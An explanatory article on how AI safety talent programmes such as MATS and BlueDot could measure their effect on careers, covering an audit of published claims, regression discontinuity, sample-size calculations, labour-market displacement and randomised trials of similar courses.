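In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, looked for comparisons of this kind in the published claims of 17 talent programmes, including BlueDot, MATS, ARENA and AI Safety Camp. Thomas-Walters used AI to find the claims and extract the figures, then checked each figure against the live page.

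| Practice | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Published a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Fixed its outcome measures before a cohort ran | 0 |
| Published a full cost per outcome, including overheads | 1 |
| Published the response rate behind its outcome claims | 2 |
| Published caveats next to its headline figure | 2 |

Every programme that mentioned what would have happened without it had asked participants to guess. Some of the most impressive figures appeared only in promotional material. LASR Labs, which runs a research fellowship, stated only in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni were in AI safety or security. The Talos Fellowship gave its figure of 70% (58 of 83 people) only in an appeal for donations.

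An audit of public pages can miss unpublished evaluations. MATS replied that Coefficient Giving had investigated its impact in detail several times without publishing the results. Coefficient Giving relies on weaker evidence in public. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of its staff, cites general arguments, surveys and conversations with people who now work on AI risk.

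Most of the 17 are research programmes, and the list counts Kairos and its programme SPAR separately. The student groups at UBC, Georgia Tech and George Washington have not published a comparison with rejected applicants either.

No programme appears to have published one since the audit, although MATS said it was working on a new analysis.

### Raw rate, effect and selection

Suppose several courses pool their records and find that 30% of their 1,000 participants work in AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, compared with 20% of near-miss applicants, whose scores fell just below the cutoff. A first estimate of the courses' effect is the difference of 10 percentage points, because similar people reached 20% without attending.

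Even 10 points may be too high, because many participants scored well above the cutoff. The table shows the invented applicants' scores, with a cutoff at 70. With real applicants, nobody could observe the last column for those admitted.

| Application score | People | Admitted | In AI safety after 18 months | Would be there without a course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59 | 600 | No | 16% | 16% |
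| 60–69 | 600 | No | 20% | 20% |
| 70–79 | 600 | Yes | 28% | 24% |
| 80–89 | 300 | Yes | 32% | 28% |
| 90–99 | 100 | Yes | 36% | 32% |

Here an applicant's chance of entering the field without a course rises by 4 points with every ten points of score, perhaps because high scorers have more experience and firmer plans. Participants average 30% with the course and would have averaged 26% without it. The raw rate therefore breaks down as:

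30% = 20% (near-miss rate) + 6 points (stronger applicants) + 4 points (effect of the course)

The simple comparison gives an effect two and a half times the true one. Using everyone who scored between 50 and 69 as the comparison group would increase the error. Their average is 18%, so the apparent effect would be 12 points.

### How regression discontinuity works

Regression discontinuity gives the same 4-point effect without using the last column. Below the cutoff, the share in AI safety rises from 16% to 20% as scores increase, and would reach 22% at a score of 70 if the trend continued. Above the cutoff, the share falls from 32% to 28% as scores decrease, and would reach 26% at 70. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff are almost identical except that one group got in, so the jump from 22% to 26% is the effect of the course.

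To do this with real applicants, organisers need to decide what counts as success before anyone looks at the results. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications as a second measure. If organisers publish the definition and the planned analysis, they can't later pick whichever result looks best.

They then use the admission records to find the score each applicant had when staff made the decision. They keep all applicants in their original group, even if an admitted applicant never turned up or a rejected one got in the following year. Otherwise the most persistent rejected applicants would move into the admitted group.

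Organisers can find the outcomes in public profiles. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* shows that hundreds of careers can be collected this way, but organisers would have to search for both groups by name, because rejected applicants have no fellowship to list. They should also report how many people they couldn't find in each group, because counting missing people as outside the field would overstate the course's effect if rejected applicants were harder to trace. The people classifying the jobs should not know which applicants were accepted.

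The analyst then fits a line on each side of the cutoff:

*Y* = *a* + *bT* + *c*(*S* − *C*) + *dT*(*S* − *C*) + error

*Y* is 1 if the person works in AI safety and 0 if not, *S* is their score, *C* is the cutoff, and *T* is 1 if they were admitted and 0 if they were rejected. The slopes *c* and *d* describe how success rises with the score, and *b* is the jump at the cutoff.

The method fails if staff adjust scores to admit applicants they favour. A reviewer who knows that an applicant is about to start a job at a safety organisation might raise a 69 to a 71, and analysts would then wrongly attribute the job to the course. Analysts can check for an unusual number of scores just above the cutoff. They can also run the same regression on something the course could not have changed, such as whether the applicant had already published safety research. A jump at the cutoff would mean that the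 two groups differed from the start.

Consent is a practical obstacle to studying past cohorts, because applicants gave their details for an admission decision, not for research on their careers. Thomas-Walters advises organisers either to ask past applicants for consent or to document why they have a legitimate interest in the research. In either case, they should replace names with codes before the analysis and report no individual's results. For future rounds, a tick box on the application form would be enough to obtain consent.

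### How similar near-miss applicants are

MATS's (2026) analysis of its own admissions suggests that its rankings of applicants are noisy. In three cohorts, information from the application explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of the fellows. A coding test predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with those ratings. When staff select applicants partly on something unrelated to later performance, the people they reject make a good comparison group.

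However, only admitted fellows have mentor ratings, and these fellows are more alike than applicants in general, so these figures probably understate how well an application distinguishes strong candidates from weak ones. The ratings also measure the quality of a fellow's work during the fellowship. Whether fellows go into AI safety also depends on how much they want to, and an application may reveal more about that than about the quality of their work.

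What rejected applicants do next also affects the comparison. Someone who narrowly misses a place at MATS may join another fellowship, and the comparison then shows only how much better MATS is than that fellowship. Rejection could discourage others from trying again, which would make MATS look more effective than it is. Organisers could ask near-miss applicants which other programmes they attended, but discouragement is harder to measure.

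### How many people a comparison needs

Even a randomised trial needs several hundred people to tell a 30% success rate from a 20% one. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number is:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With 30% and 20%, this gives about 290 people in each group. Regression discontinuity needs more because admission and score are closely linked, so their effects are hard to separate. The standard multiplier is 1 / (1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation between admission and score. If scores follow a bell curve and half the applicants get in, *r*² is about 0.64 and the multiplier is 2.75. In a narrow band centred on the cutoff, scores are spread roughly evenly, so *r*² is 0.75 and the multiplier is 4.

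| Success rates compared | Randomised trial, per group | Discontinuity, bell curve | Discontinuity, narrow band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 20% | 36 | 100 | 140 |
| 30% and 20% | 290 | 800 | 1,160 |
| 10% and 5% | 430 | 1,200 | 1,700 |
| 30% and 26% | 1,970 | 5,400 | 7,900 |

The last row shows the true effect in the invented example. The example's 1,000 participants would be too few to detect that effect reliably, even in a randomised trial.

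MATS made about 120 offers for summer 2026 and put around 63 applicants on a waiting list. If half of those on the list later worked in AI safety, the share of fellows who did so would have to be about 20 percentage points higher for the comparison to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Thomas-Walters therefore recommends pooling several programmes or, if that isn't possible, comparing the people admitted with near-miss applicants. Pooling would show whether such programmes work on average, but not which ones work.

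Introductory courses have more participants but often too few rejected applicants for a precise comparison. BlueDot turned down only 108 people for its 2022 course, though it could still look up whether they entered the field. If 20% of them had, compared with 32% of the participants who were not already in it, the difference would be 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9. That estimate would be imprecise, but it would still be better evidence of the course's effect than the published rise from 5% to 37%.

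A non-significant result from a small study doesn't prove that a course doesn't work. If the estimate is 5 points with a margin of error of 15, the course may have had no effect or a very large one. Organisers should say in advance how large an effect would justify the cost, and then publish the whole range of plausible effects.

### Objections from organisers

Some organisers think that comparing applicants just above and below the admission cutoff would mean studying the wrong people. One person who has worked with ML4Good replied to the audit that a bootcamp of 15 is run mostly for its three best participants, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. Comparing the fifteenth applicant with the sixteenth would not measure the bootcamp's effect on those three. Thomas-Walters answered that outstanding applicants are the most likely to enter the field without help, so a programme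 may make more difference to borderline ones.

That is plausible for whether people enter the field, but less so for what they do there. MATS may have had little effect on whether its best fellows worked on AI safety but a large effect on whether they founded Apollo Research. A trial won't settle this either, because such successes are rare. Researchers would need about 2,300 people per group to detect a doubling from 1% to 2% in the share of participants who found an organisation. Detailed histories of how each organisation began are probably better evidence here than any comparison of averages. A funder deciding whether to pay for ten more places still needs the estimate at the cutoff.

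ML4Good doesn't always fill a fixed number of seats. If 15 of 100 applicants meet its standard, it runs a bootcamp for 15, even if it could have taken 25. Regression discontinuity works with a cutoff like this, which isn't arbitrary, as long as staff apply it consistently and nothing else changes suddenly at the same point. Setting the standard before applications arrive is safer than choosing it afterwards, when staff can see who would fall on each side.

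MATS is difficult to study this way because it has no single ranking of applicants. Mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and MATS says it cannot make them accept anyone else. In 2026, MATS did apply a common score earlier in the process, and about 600 applicants reached the final stage. But those who only just reached it almost never got a place, so comparing them with applicants who just missed it would reveal nothing about the fellowship. An analyst could instead use the rankings and offers mentors have already made, recording how far each finalist was from a mentor's last offer and then combining the results across mentors.

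MATS's other main objection is urgency. It expects artificial general intelligence within a few years, thinks every cohort counts, and says its most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. This is a reasonable argument against randomising its places. If application scores correlate at 0.5 with later performance and there are two applicants for each place, choosing fellows at random instead of taking the top half would lower their average performance by about 0.4 standard deviations. That could waste a good deal of mentors' time.

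Urgency is a poor argument against studying past cohorts, though. The outcomes for the 2024 cohorts already exist, so nobody has to admit a weaker fellow or wait 18 months to study them. And if only a few years are left, spending them on a programme that adds little would be a serious mistake.

Another objection is that selection is useful in itself, because employers with hundreds of applications can treat a place on a competitive fellowship as a sign of quality, much as they would a degree from a well-known university. Thomas-Walters accepts this and suggests asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person. A near-miss comparison would count a job someone got because of this signal as an effect of the programme, even though the teaching may have contributed nothing. If selection accounts for most of the benefit, organisers could provide it much more cheaply by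 publishing a list of their finalists.

### Displacement

A participant who gets a job adds little to the field if an equally good person would otherwise have taken it. *New talent is coming to AI safety* cites one organisation that reports 670 applications for a single post, and one hiring manager who routinely finds at least 20 candidates per round who seem ready to advance. If a course helps one of those candidates get the job, it has changed that person's career, but the employer might have hired someone almost as good without the course.

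Even a perfect randomised trial can overstate how many workers a course adds to the field, because participants may take jobs that would otherwise have gone to the comparison group. Suppose 100 people attend a course, 100 similar people don't, and employers will fill 50 jobs from these 200 people whether or not the course runs. Without the course, each group would get 25 jobs. With it, participants get 30 and the others get 20. The measured rates of 30% and 20% would be correct, but the field would have exactly as many workers as it would have had without the course.

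In reality, some posts would stay empty without the course. A simple adjustment is:

workers added = extra participants hired × (1 − share of posts that someone equally good would have filled)

If a course leads to ten more participants being hired, but eight of those jobs would otherwise have gone to equally good candidates, it has added two workers. The displaced candidates may also find other jobs in the field, perhaps displacing others in turn, so the final effect depends on the total number of jobs.

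The same article reports that posts remain open for months despite many applications, and that some organisations would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. In those cases, a course that produced one convincing candidate could add a worker to the field without displacing another applicant. But employers may also be turning down people who could do the job, in which case training more applicants would not help much.

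Displacement is probably greatest among junior researchers. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programmes in 2026, about as many as now work full time in the whole field. According to the same estimate, the field is instead short of senior mentors, experienced managers and people who can run programmes or award grants. A student who has just finished an introductory course cannot fill any of these roles for some years. But programmes can also create posts, since some alumni start organisations that hire others.

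Hardly anyone has asked employers about this. The closest example Thomas-Walters found was from 80,000 Hours, which noted that the organisations that hired 15 people it had helped to place had not otherwise been considering them. It would be more useful to ask employers, when they make an offer, what they would have done if the candidate had not applied. Researchers could also record how long posts stay open and how often employers readvertise them. Without such data, even a well-designed trial of how a course affects its students' careers will leave the course's effect on the field unknown.

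### A study of conference attendees

Related organisations have tried comparisons like these. In 2024, Fodor and Tidmarsh published a comparison of people who did and didn't attend the 2023 EAGx conference in Melbourne, which they had helped to organise. EAGx conferences bring together people interested in effective altruism, and organisers usually judge them by asking attendees what they got out of the event.

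Fodor and Tidmarsh did not ask about the conference at all. They surveyed attendees shortly before it about what they had recently done and what they believed, including how many effective altruism events they had been to, how much they had donated and how important they thought AI risk was. They put the same questions to non-attendees, mostly from a mailing list and Facebook groups, in the following weeks. Six months later they surveyed both groups again and calculated:

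estimated effect = (attendees after − attendees before) − (non-attendees after − non-attendees before)

This design, called difference-in-differences, allows the groups to start at different levels. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the conference.

Of 20 numerical measures, only donations showed a significant difference. Attendees gave A$43 more than before, and non-attendees gave A$1,263 less. The timing of the surveys probably explains this. Australians who donate once a year often do so before the tax year ends in June, so the September survey captured those gifts and the March survey did not. With three large donors removed, the difference fell to A$341 and was no longer significant. On everything else, both groups gave nearly the same answers as they had six months earlier.

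Only 38 attendees and 40 non-attendees completed both surveys. Readers calculated that a study of this size had about a 23% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 on the survey's scales, and that it would need around 200 people per group for an 80% chance. The groups were poorly matched, since attendees began with an average of 12.9 friends in the movement and non-attendees with 4.9. The attendees who responded were only about 15% of all attendees, and they may have been unusually committed already, which would have left little room for an increase.

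The study is still good evidence that the conference did not greatly change the typical respondent. The organisers of EAGx events accepted this but said they mainly aim for major career changes among a few people, which the survey could easily have missed. Feedback forms and a before-and-after comparison gave very different impressions of the same kind of event, and AI safety courses mostly rely on feedback forms.

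Fodor and Tidmarsh suggest that a larger conference could take about 60 borderline applicants, admit half of them at random and pay everyone to answer a survey six months later. With 30 people per group, one trial would have only about a 15% chance of detecting a difference between a 30% success rate and a 20% one. Ten conferences using the same questions could combine their results to reach 300 people per group.

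### Two randomised courses

The closest precedent for an AI safety fellowship is a nine-week online course on helping animals effectively, which ended with support for writing a career plan. Animal Advocacy Careers' *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* reports a trial of the course. The organisation invited a random 161 of its 321 applicants to enrol and turned down the rest. It registered its plans in advance and surveyed both groups six months after they applied.

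Animal Advocacy Careers found encouraging differences in career plans, though not in attitudes. But more people in the control group than in the course group failed to answer, so the respondents were no longer random halves of the same pool. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reanalysed the data using other methods and found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant. The measured effect is also diluted, because only 120 of the 161 people invited completed at least a tenth of the course and only 42 finished it. This diluted effect is the right one to use when deciding whether to offer the course, but it understates the course's effect on someone who completes it.

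To get around the missing answers, the organisation looked up applicants' jobs on LinkedIn 7.5 to 13 months after they applied. It found those results promising too, but warned that judging the jobs was subjective and that most people had not had enough time to act on their plans. An AI safety course could use the same method but wait longer and have the jobs judged by someone who didn't know which applicants had taken the course.

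The British government ran its own trial and kept almost everyone in it. The Evaluation Task Force's *Evaluation Academy 2025* (2025) describes a five-day course that prepares civil servants to teach their colleagues how to evaluate policies. Departments nominated 118 suitable people for 63 places. The organisers surveyed all 118, then assigned the places at random within each department. The other 55 joined a waiting list for the same course in November.

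At the end of the July course, 96.6% of the 118 people answered a second survey. The control group had good reason to reply, since they were about to take the course and the request came from within government. The table shows the differences between the groups, adjusted for people's answers to the first survey, department and grade.

| Outcome | Effect of being offered a place | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
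| Confidence in teaching evaluation, five-point scale | +0.84 | 0.60 to 1.08 |
| People they would feel comfortable asking for advice | +8.0 | 2.2 to 14.0 |
| Correct answers on a knowledge test | +3 percentage points | −1 to 7 |

The course clearly made participants more confident and better connected, but any gain in knowledge was small, perhaps because they already knew a good deal. If the Evaluation Task Force had asked only about confidence, the course would have looked more successful. The gains in confidence and connections were self-reported, and participants answered in a room with their classmates while the waiting group answered online. The trial ended on the last day of the course, so it did not measure whether the confidence lasted or made anyone a better teacher.

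A sample of 118 people was enough for this trial because its largest effects were about one standard deviation. An AI safety course is unlikely to change career plans by that much. But the trial shows that organisers can randomise a short course, run it as normal and get responses from nearly everyone.

### A cheap trial for an introductory course

An introductory course is easier to randomise than MATS, because it does not rely on scarce senior mentors and its organisers usually just want students who will do the reading. Georgia Tech's group could have filled its oversubscribed technical course in autumn 2025 by lottery among the applicants who met its standard, and lost almost nothing by doing so.

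Organisers would announce the draw on the application form, explain that scores can't reliably distinguish between qualified applicants, and ask for permission to follow up with everyone. They could admit a few outstanding people without a draw and leave them out of the analysis, but the result would then not apply to them. One reader of the audit suggested giving those who lose the draw a certificate saying they had qualified. This would soften the disappointment and give both groups the same signal to show employers, so any difference in their careers would be more likely to come from the course.

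Before the draw, everyone who qualified would answer a short survey on their risk estimate, how likely they were to pursue a career in AI safety and whether they had already taken steps towards one. Organisers should tell applicants that their answers can't affect the draw. A computer would then assign places separately among those who already planned a safety career and those who didn't, so that the share with such plans was the same among people who got a place and people who didn't. At the end of the course, both groups would answer the same questions on the same day.

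Linking each person's two answers makes a much smaller trial possible:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − *r*²) / *e*²

Here *r* is the correlation between first and last answers, and *e* is the effect in standard deviations. To detect an effect of 0.3 with a correlation of 0.7, organisers would need about 90 people per group who answered both times, compared with 175 if they could not link each person's two answers. A few student groups using the same survey could reach 90 in a term. Paying all 180 people $50 each for the final survey would cost $9,000 and might prevent the uneven response that spoiled the animal advocacy trial.

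A waiting list is fairer than a lottery in which the losers never get a place. It works well for measuring beliefs and plans, but less well for jobs, because the second group will have taken the course by the time jobs are measured. If the groups start four months apart, a follow-up at 18 months mostly measures the effect of taking the course four months sooner. To measure effects on careers, organisers need some qualified applicants who are not offered a place during the follow-up period, although they could still read the material or apply elsewhere.

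The career comparison also needs the larger sample of about 290 people per group, which is more than any single student club could recruit. BlueDot trained roughly that many people a month in 2024. If it had twice as many qualified applicants as places for one month, it could fill both groups from that intake. If the true rates are closer to 10% and 7%, the comparison would need about 1,350 people per group, and BlueDot would take less than five months to train that many at its 2024 rate.

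Twelve and 18 months after the draw, organisers could look up everyone who entered it, including those who won a place but never came. If they record the month each person started full-time work in AI safety, they can see whether people who missed out on a place catch up with those who won one, which would suggest that the course mainly helped people start sooner.
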